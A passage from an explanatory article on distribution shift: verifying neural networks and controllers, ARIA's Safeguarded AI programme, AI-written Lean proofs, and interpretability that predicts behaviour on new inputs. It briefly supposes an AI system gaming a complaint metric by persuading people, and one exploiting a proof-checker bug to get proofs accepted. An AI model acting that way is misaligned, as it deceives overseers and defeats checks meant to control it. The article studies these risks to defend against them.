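Amir and colleagues tried this on four tasks. In Mountain Car, a network drives a car out of a valley. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, based on 30 measurements of recent traffic. The arithmetic networks receive ten numbers and must learn to add the first two and ignore the rest. In each task, the researchers also ran all the networks on inputs from the new domain to see which ones performed well.

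| Task | Training conditions | New domain | Networks that did badly there | Networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | platform from −2.4 to 2.4 | positions from −10 to 10 | 11 of 16 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | positions from −1.2 to 0.6 | positions from −2.4 to 0.9, with a more distant goal | 4 of 16 | 5 |
| Aurora | starts at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | starts at up to 8 times capacity | 9 of 16 | 3 |
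| Arithmetic | numbers from −10 to 10 | numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 3 |

All the networks the method kept had done well. Random selection of the same number would have had about a 2% chance of keeping only good networks for Cartpole, 18% for Mountain Car, 6% for Aurora and 8% for arithmetic. Success on all four is therefore very unlikely to be luck. However, the arithmetic test was easier than it looks, because the researchers trained 50 networks and used only the five that did best and the five that did worst on the new range. The method also discarded many good networks, including seven of the twelve in Mountain Car.

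Verification took a lot of computation for such small networks. Cartpole alone took 48,000 queries, some of which ran for hours. Amir and colleagues therefore checked whether searches that need less computation would be good enough. One such search uses the gradient to change the input step by step so that the disagreement increases. On one set of Aurora networks, it found the same maximum as the verifier for 104 of 120 pairs and a smaller one for the other 16. Because of these errors, one of three rules for discarding networks kept a bad network. On Cartpole and Mountain Car, all three rules kept a bad network.

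Trying 1,000 random inputs also left bad networks in some runs, although on Cartpole it gave the same three networks as the verifier when the rule was to discard the worst quarter. Another alternative was to select by uncertainty, by taking the group of three Cartpole networks whose outputs varied least on 10,000 sampled inputs. Of the 560 possible groups, the one selected this way included a bad network.

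### When networks share a mistake

The verifier proves only that networks agree, and inferring that they are correct relies on the Karenina hypothesis. The experiments give this hypothesis some support. Among the discarded networks, the largest disagreement between two good ones was on average 21% to 63% smaller than between two bad ones, depending on the task. The 21% figure came from one set of Aurora networks.

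The hypothesis is plausible if networks fail because of their random seeds, since different seeds produce different mistakes. But networks can also fail because of the training data they share. Suppose that w networks follow the same wrong rule, c networks follow the right one, and the largest difference between the two rules over the domain is D. Each wrong network then scores cD/(k − 1) and each right one scores wD/(k − 1), so the smaller group gets the worse scores. With 11 wrong networks and 5 right ones, as in Cartpole, the first round would discard four of the right ones and the second would discard the last. The method worked on Cartpole because the 11 wrong networks did not all make the same mistake.

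CoinRun agents trained with different seeds could all learn to run right. They would then agree on levels where the coin is elsewhere, and all be wrong. The skin-lesion classifiers that relied on surgical ink could share a mistake in the same way. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the networks it selects are correct. The method also assumes that each problem has a single solution, so it may discard a network that solves the problem in an unusual way.

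Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If an input has one correct output and two networks differ on it by α, at least one of them is wrong by α/2 or more. The verifier also returns the input, so a developer can find a failure on unfamiliar inputs without knowing the right answer. Networks that agree can both be wrong. Three arithmetic networks that survived selection had largest errors of 57 to 85 on sums of up to 2,000. Averaging their outputs reduced the largest error to 36.

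### Following a controller through time

Another way to avoid specifying the right output is to specify the result. For example, a specification can require that two cars never collide without giving the ideal braking force at every moment. The verifier then has to check the network together with the physical system it controls, which is called *closed-loop verification*.

Closed-loop verification starts with a set of possible states, such as ranges for the cars' positions and speeds. It bounds the network's output over the whole set, uses the equations of motion to enclose every state that could follow, and repeats this from the new set. If no enclosure includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period checked. The network's actions help determine its later inputs, so a small change at the start can lead to situations that were absent from training. The method calculates which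 situations could arise, so nobody has to guess how often they occur.

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, includes a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car suddenly brakes, and the car behind it must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the following car does so for the next five seconds from every permitted starting state, each in at most four seconds of computing. Three tools also found that a controller for a simulated aeroplane violates its specification from some permitted starting states.

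The main obstacle is that each enclosure is slightly too large and the next one starts from it, so the error accumulates. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, simulations looked safe, but the enclosures computed by CORA, one of the tools, grew until they were useless. No tool solved this benchmark for the full set of starting states. A drone benchmark took CORA 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify it only with each starting range cut to a hundredth of its width. All the networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

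The result can also depend on how people model the system around the network. Three tools proved that a neural network swings a pendulum into its target range when it sets the force every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next update. The fourth tool, immrax, can only handle networks that adjust the force continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

Another benchmark is a system related to ACAS Xu that gives a pilot instructions to climb or descend. The pilot can follow each instruction with a range of accelerations. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe over the ten steps checked when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but unsafe when the pilot always chooses the one that brings it closest to the other aircraft. A proof that assumes the middle acceleration would not cover a pilot who responds differently,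 even with the same network and input ranges.

### Standing in for the camera

The ARCH-COMP controllers receive a few physical quantities as inputs, but many real controllers use a camera. Verifying a camera-based controller requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition* that "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead" is hard to define mathematically, because the image also depends on the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road.

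Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using pictures from a camera on its wing. The controller reduces each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, which still leaves 128 inputs. The researchers replaced the camera with a second network, an image generator trained to produce such pictures from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The other two, called latent variables, represent everything else that can change the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller creates a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

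The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all values of the latent variables. The team then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. This analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its initial heading error is fairly small. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of straight ahead gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

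The proof covers only images that the generator can make. The generator's training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and the team left other weather and times of day for future work. The researchers also chose the range of the latent variables by hand, cutting it from ±1 to ±0.8 because values near the edge of the original range produced odd-looking images.

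They calculated how far each training picture is from the nearest picture the generator can make. This check can reveal parts of the training data that the generator failed to learn. For example, it exposed a rejected version that left out large parts of the centre line. The training data also contained no rain, but the check cannot reveal that gap because there are no rainy pictures to compare.

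Other checks test whether the generated picture matches the state it is supposed to show. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator produces a picture of a car at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the two distances nearly match. Such a proof shows that the picture is accurate only to the extent that the second network estimates distance accurately.

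Verification is harder with larger images. Cai and colleagues studied a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, using four latent variables that could each vary by only ±0.01. They divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, and a verifier proved 2,669 others safe. The remaining 3,868 were undecided because errors built up over many short steps. When the controller made five decisions a second instead of twenty, only 3.5% of the cells were undecided, but the car crashed from 4.4% more cells.

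Latent variables have no direct physical meaning in these generators, so it is unclear what conditions a range of ±0.8 or ±0.01 represents. Researchers have tried two opposite remedies. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one picture, and trained the generator to make the controller respond as it would to the real picture. Their bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the earlier type of generator. In a camera version of Cartpole, they could settle about 92% of the starting states. But because each state has only one picture, a proof cannot cover variation in light or weather.

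Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latent variables but tied each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting, by training the generator on simulated pictures labelled with the simulated conditions. A range of values then corresponds to a range of real conditions, so an engineer can judge whether it is wide enough. They settled every cell of the braking problem for an earlier generator by using improved verification methods. They also settled over 80% of a colour version, which nobody had verified before, with their own generator.

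This lets researchers state a proof in terms that matter for distribution shift, such as "for every brightness between these two levels". However, the proof covers only the conditions that someone has named, simulated and varied. It also depends on how closely the generated pictures match real ones, which the researchers measure on sample pictures but do not prove.

### The operational design domain

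Engineers call the conditions in which a system is supposed to work its *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, these might include certain types of road, kinds of weather and times of day. Engineers use this domain to choose training data and tests, and it is the natural source of a specification's input region.

Turning a written description of the operating domain into a set of inputs that a proof can cover is difficult, because the description is in words and a network receives numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the domain in which a network works can differ from the one its designers described. They show a picture of street art that a standard object detector labels as a bus, although nothing about the scene would trouble a human driver. Fog, on the other hand, may be less difficult for a network than for a person.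 Adding detail to the written description may therefore create false confidence. Ryan and McDermid would rather examine the network to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

Once a system leaves the region in its specification, the proof gives no information about what it will do. Even a brief departure can matter after conditions return to normal. If glare produces one picture that the generator could not have made, the aircraft may steer in a way the proof does not cover. When the pictures become normal again, the guarantee resumes only if the aircraft is still in a cell from which the verifier proved it safe.

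A system with such a proof therefore needs a monitor that detects when inputs fall outside the region the proof covers, and a safe fallback. For a temperature range, a simple sensor is enough. For camera images, the monitor has to decide whether an image belongs to a region that nobody can describe in words, and it will make mistakes.

Suppose that the system leaves its region on a share e of trips, that the monitor misses a share m of these exits, and that the emergency response fails in a share f of those it detects. If the proof holds for the real system inside the region, then

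share of trips with a failure ≤ e · (m + f).

If the car leaves its region on one trip in a thousand, the monitor misses 1% of exits, and the emergency response always works, the bound is one failure in 100,000 trips. But m and f usually have to come from testing. Showing that m is below 1% takes about 300 exits with no misses, by the rule for tests without failures, and those exits have to be a fair sample of the exits that happen in use.

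## Could a proof rule out catastrophe in the real world?

Closed-loop verification combines the network with equations for the motion of two cars, so it can prove that the cars never collide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this idea to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The proposal, called *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect everything that matters for safety. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

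The proposal is partly a response to distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that later inputs will differ from the test inputs, because powerful AI systems will themselves create new situations. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the world model stays accurate in those situations.

### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

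| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of a group of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
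| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the developers at least know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered. At level 10, people can also read and check the proof. A single project can mix levels, for instance by using a precise model of its machinery and a looser one of the people around it. But a level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator. The proofs about camera-based controllers had this weakness because they covered only the pictures that an image generator could make.

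### Checking the output instead of the network

Network verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, but guaranteed safe AI does not always need them to, because the proof can be about something the AI system produces, such as a plan, a program or a controller. An untrusted model could write a controller together with a proof that it is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof before anyone switched the controller on. The model's behavior on unfamiliar requests would then matter less, because a controller that violates the specification would have no valid proof. The controller would still face distribution shift once it was running.

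This approach may also need less understanding of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing chess well. Similarly, it may be easier to write an understandable model of a system's environment than to understand the system itself.

A related approach is to replace the network with a program. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that converted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from training. By contrast, the arithmetic networks that Amir and colleagues trained on small numbers made large errors on bigger ones. Tegmark calls his case a toy example. For most of what a language model does, such as giving advice,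 there is no equally clear definition of a correct answer.

### A battery for a power grid

Suppose that a large battery has to keep the frequency of a power grid close to 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when people use more power than the power stations supply, and rises when they use less. Let x be the difference from 50 Hz, u the power that the battery supplies in gigawatts (negative when it is charging), and w the surplus or shortfall in the rest of the grid. A very simple world model is

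rate of change of x = 0.1 · (u + w) Hz per second, with w between −1 and 1.

Engineers would get the factor 0.1 from physics and measurements, and the limits on w from a list of power stations. The model lets w take any sequence of values within those limits, without assigning probabilities to them, and the proof has to cover every sequence.

The specification comes from the grid operator, who requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. An AI system proposes a controller that reads the frequency once a second and sets u = −2.5x until the next reading. In the worst case for low frequencies, w stays at −1 for the whole second, and x ends at

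x + 0.1 · (−2.5x − 1) = 0.75x − 0.1.

If x starts at −0.5, it therefore ends no lower than −0.475. By symmetry, if it starts at 0.5, it ends no higher than 0.475. Between readings, the worst case moves in a straight line from the starting value to the final one, so it also stays within the limits. The same argument applies to every later second, which proves that the controller meets the specification as long as the model is accurate.

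A real grid has far too many variables for an argument by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a neural network to act as a certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number that always falls as the system moves, so the system must settle down. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier.

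How wrong can the assumptions about the battery be before the proof fails? The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the model | Proof holds up to |
|---|---|---|
| Largest surplus or shortfall | 1 GW | 1.25 GW |
| Frequency change per second for each GW | 0.1 Hz | 0.44 Hz |
| Error of the frequency meter | 0 Hz | 0.1 Hz |

The second value rises when wind and solar power replace power stations whose heavy spinning turbines slow changes in frequency. It could quadruple without invalidating the proof. The limit on the shortfall has a margin of only 25%, so it is likely to be exceeded first. If a storm disconnects two power stations that supply 0.8 GW each, the frequency leaves the permitted range in the sixth second. A double loss like this may never have happened before, so the training data and tests may not include it. The model also doesn't account for the battery running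 empty, so other power stations have to make up the shortfall before that happens.

### When the model is wrong

The most obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world model can be wrong, especially in new conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learned models are "confidently incorrect in novel situations". They propose including the uncertainty in the model. If the data support probabilities, the model can combine many theories and weight each by how well it fits. Otherwise, it can allow a range of possibilities, as the grid model does for w.

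They also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The battery controller takes about 31.5 million one-second steps a year. To be 99% sure that the model holds all year, ε has to be below about one in three billion. Showing this from observation alone would take about 300 years of records with no exceptions, by the rule for tests without failures. In practice, engineers would rely on what they know about power stations and turbines, but such knowledge may not exist in a less well-understood field.

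Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an engineer can look at the limit of 1 GW and object to it. But stating the assumptions does not show that they are accurate enough for a strong guarantee. They further argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Also, even if the AI system has an accurate model, people may be unable to read it.

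The proposal therefore includes a safe fallback and a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong. The guarantee only holds if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks part of that condition. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, objects that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were a real guarantee. The objection is fair against anyone who promises safety in all circumstances, but Martinez Suñe, a researcher who now works on the British programme, replies that the approach aims for a known limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero.

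A proof may also fail to describe the machine in use. The Perseverance rover's engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that helped it land on Mars in 2021. This could not rule out a defective transistor, and it did not cover the physical process of landing. Users of an online AI service cannot even see which program is running. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

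### Defining harm and measuring people

Power grids suit this approach because engineers know the equations and the specification is a simple numerical limit. The approach is much harder to apply to gene synthesis, where companies make DNA to order and a screening program decides which orders to refuse. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify whether the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a set limit. The system's world model would have to cover the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

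Nobody has a model like that. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterial cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some diseases take years to develop. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

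Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting state of the system it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as the laws of physics. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map was 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). But the battery controller needs only one meter reading, which can be wrong by 0.1 Hz.

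Dalrymple and colleagues would infer the missing facts from data and allow cautiously for any remaining uncertainty. But that caution can make a screening program useless. If the model cannot rule out that an ordinary gene is dangerous, the program has to refuse the order, and with our present knowledge of biology it might refuse nearly every order.

A narrower claim would be far easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For example, a specification could require the machine to refuse every order that contains a long stretch of DNA from a fixed list. Checking an order only involves comparing strings of letters, so a proof could cover every possible order. The assumption most likely to fail under distribution shift is that every dangerous sequence resembles one on the list. If someone used AI to design a pathogen with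 a new sequence, the machine could make it without violating the specification. Someone could also order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them.

Harm is even harder to define for a system that talks to people. Whether advice harms someone depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that measurable stand-ins for harm, such as the number of complaints, can stop matching what people care about once a capable system optimises for them. For example, an AI system might reduce complaints by persuading people not to complain.

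One could model a person as a set of possible behaviours and require the system to be safe for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do. But if the set includes everything a person might do after reading the system's answer, almost any useful answer could lead to harm. If the set is smaller, somebody has to show that nothing important is missing. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do this for human psychology, particularly when the AI system may be able to exploit it.

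Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They add that we can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even when we cannot specify it for one of its parts, as with the rule against collisions. This helps with physical accidents, but manipulation and misinformation have no equally simple measure.

### The British programme changes course

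The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a lead author of the proposal. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks that its outputs meet such guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were, as of April 2025, due to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

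The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. General-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to gain many of these abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and verification.

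ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on applications in the physical world. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says that rapid progress had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can use such a model directly. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

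ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Proofs suit this work because programming languages have exact rules, and a specification can cover every input a program might receive, including the unexpected ones that attackers look for. There is also evidence from HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, that proofs help in practice. Experts attacked a crewed helicopter and other systems that had formally verified components. The components Ammann mentions, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood the attacks.

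The programme's own results are still modest. ARIA highlights one, from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the supply chains' processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. Theoretical projects have been working on languages for world models and specifications. Their intended output, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, is a dissertation-length definition of these languages. Neither page describes an AI system in use with a quantitative safety guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the change of direction makes it a better test of verified software than of the original proposal.

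### When proofs become cheap

Large proofs used to take years of expert work, but AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Many of these proofs use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct. Anthropic has since announced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

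The same skills are useful for software. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that copied its input in both directions without compressing anything would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also does not cover what happens when the program opens a damaged or malicious file. In March, de Moura described the result as holding for every possible input, but the theorem presented in May covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes).

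AI can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that studies existing software, writes specifications for it and proves theorems about it with almost no human involvement. On three real projects, it produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs show that AI-written specifications can be useful. But a program can satisfy a thousand easy statements and still crash the drone, so the number of theorems is little evidence that the specifications cover what matters.

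An AI-written specification can also repeat the mistakes of the program it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing old software with verified versions and using AI to infer the intended function from the old code. If the AI treats a bug in the old code as intended, the proof will guarantee that the new program has the same bug. A person who knows what the software is for has to notice the bug.

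As proofs become easier, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them. AI could help by finding a case where two proposed specifications disagree. For the power grid, one might require the frequency to stay within the limits at every moment, and the other only at each one-second reading. A brief dip below the lower limit between readings would violate only the first, and the grid operator could decide whether to allow it.

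The proof checker can also be wrong. The security company Trail of Bits presents a tiny false proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. This does not mean that Anthropic's long proof is wrong, and de Moura and colleagues can fix such a bug once somebody finds it. But an AI system under pressure to produce accepted proofs might find a bug before people do. Independent checkers reduce this risk because a false proof would have to get past all of them.

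Proofs that take little effort to produce do help with distribution shift when somebody notices that conditions have changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. The grid operator could get a new proof every evening, based on the power stations due to run the next day and the largest shortfall their failure could cause. If the forecast included a storm, the operator could raise the limit on w from 1 GW to 1.6 GW. The proof for u = −2.5x would then fail, and the AI system would have to propose a stronger controller before the storm arrived.

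## Can a model's internals predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can study a model's internals on familiar inputs, predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and run it to check, even when nobody can write the specification that a proof needs. Few have done this. Researchers more often test an explanation by changing an activation and checking that the output changes as expected, usually on the kind of input that the explanation came from.

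### Two rules for the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the equal-count rule, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

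| String | Opening minus closing brackets, from the left | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | no | no | yes |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | yes | no | no |

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "))((", on which the rules disagree.

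All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the equal-count rule requires, while another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data could change the share rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen models followed neither of the two intended rules on the new strings. They answered yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those whose correct answer is no. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished models suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

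### Forecasts from attention

A transformer contains many *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head assigns a weight to every earlier position and gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

Some heads separated the brackets where the running total in the table is below zero from the rest. In "()))", for example, the total is below zero at the last two brackets, and such a head gives both of them more weight than the first two, or both of them less. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it makes this separation on at least 80% of the familiar strings in which the total is below zero at some brackets but not others. They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

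No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. Lacking a hierarchical head is weaker evidence of how a model will answer, because 32% of the models that rejected more than half of the strings also lacked one.

The researchers compared predictors using *AUC-ROC*, which here is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen nesting model higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The hierarchical-head rule scored 0.85 on held-out models. A classifier trained on five general attention statistics, such as the weight on the last tenth of the string, scored 0.88.

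However, a predictor that knew only how each model was trained scored 0.95. The number of layers and the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, largely determine which rule a model learns, so looking inside was unnecessary when other models with the same settings were available for comparison. When the researchers held back every model with a particular combination of layer count and weight decay, the score for training settings fell to 0.54, while the head rule still scored 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. Internals are more useful for a model trained in a new way, although they also become less reliable.

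Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models have 19 million parameters each and differ essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings cannot explain differences in their behavior. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", however, the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Moving the main auxiliary to the front gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

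This time the sign was a head that consistently put more than a fifth of its weight on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The reported rates imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. The sign is informative, but predictions based on it would be wrong for 22 of the 79 models.

### Finding a variable inside Llama

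A developer may also want to know whether a model will answer a particular unfamiliar prompt correctly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2024.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom were working at the shop. Tom decided to give a book to". The model has to name the person mentioned only once, here Anna. In a simple account of how it does this, the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. V denotes the result of the first step.

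*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such a simple account is true of a network. If it is true, changing V in the account and changing the matching part of the network's activations must lead to the same answer. *Distributed alignment search* is a method for finding that matching part. It takes two prompts, a base and a source, and records the activation r at the same place for each. It then builds a mixed activation:

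r_mixed = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source.

The matrix Q selects a few directions in activation space. The formula takes the part of the activation along those directions from the source and everything else from the base. Suppose the base is the sentence about Anna and Tom, and the unrepeated name comes second in the source. If the directions in Q encode V, the model should now answer "Tom", the second name in the base.

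The search adjusts Q to minimise the average of

−log P(answer that the simple account predicts),

and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts, all of which Llama answered correctly. The share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer measures how well the search has worked.

### Checking how the model reached an answer

With V located, Huang and colleagues could check whether an answer to a new prompt came from the same mechanism. Their main method is *counterfactual simulation*. They run the model on the new prompt, copy the V part of its activation into runs on k familiar prompts, and compare the results with what the simple account predicts:

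score = (number of runs that give the predicted answer) / k.

For example, a new prompt might name two Chinese poets, and the model might answer with the second. If V caused that answer, copying it into the sentence about Anna and Tom should produce "Tom". If the copies produce a mixture of names, the model probably reached its answer about the poets in some other way, and that answer is more likely to be wrong.

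Using many familiar prompts averages out the influence of everything else in the activation. If B stands for everything else, the method estimates

P(answer | V) = average over B of P(answer | V, B).

*Value probing* needs fewer runs. A probe learns to read V from activations on familiar prompts and gives a probability for each possible value. The score for a new prompt is the highest of these probabilities:

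score = maximum over values v of P(V = v | activation).

If the probe gives "second" a probability of 0.98, the model has probably computed V as usual. A probability of 0.55 suggests that the activation lies between the familiar patterns.

Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which is useful when failures are rare. But both assume that the familiar mechanism is the right one. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was doing what it had done in training, so a check for the familiar mechanism could have missed the mistake. The bracket experiment tests this kind of failure, because both of its rules work perfectly in training.

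### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues made two changes to each of five tasks. The percentages show how often Llama gave the right answer.

| Task | Familiar prompts | After one change | After another change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | 96% | new currency symbol: 91% | typing errors: 80% |
| Give the unrepeated name | 98% | Chinese poets' names: 83% | reworded prompt: 71% |
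| Name a city's country | 90% | labels in Japanese: 86% | example cities all from one country: 78% |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 65% | options called Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta: 60% | extra option, "The correct answer is A": 55% |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | 97% | longer passages: 96% | reworded prompt: 92% |

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and AUC-ROC here measures how well a method ranks the right answers above the wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. It improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, the best of which averaged about 0.72.

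Some of those earlier methods did very well on familiar prompts but poorly on changed ones. A probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on the price task, but only 0.63 after the currency symbol changed. On the name task, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers reworded the prompt. The best version of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 with the new currency symbol, and scored 0.997 on the poets' names. Value probing was less reliable, scoring only 0.61 on the poets' names.

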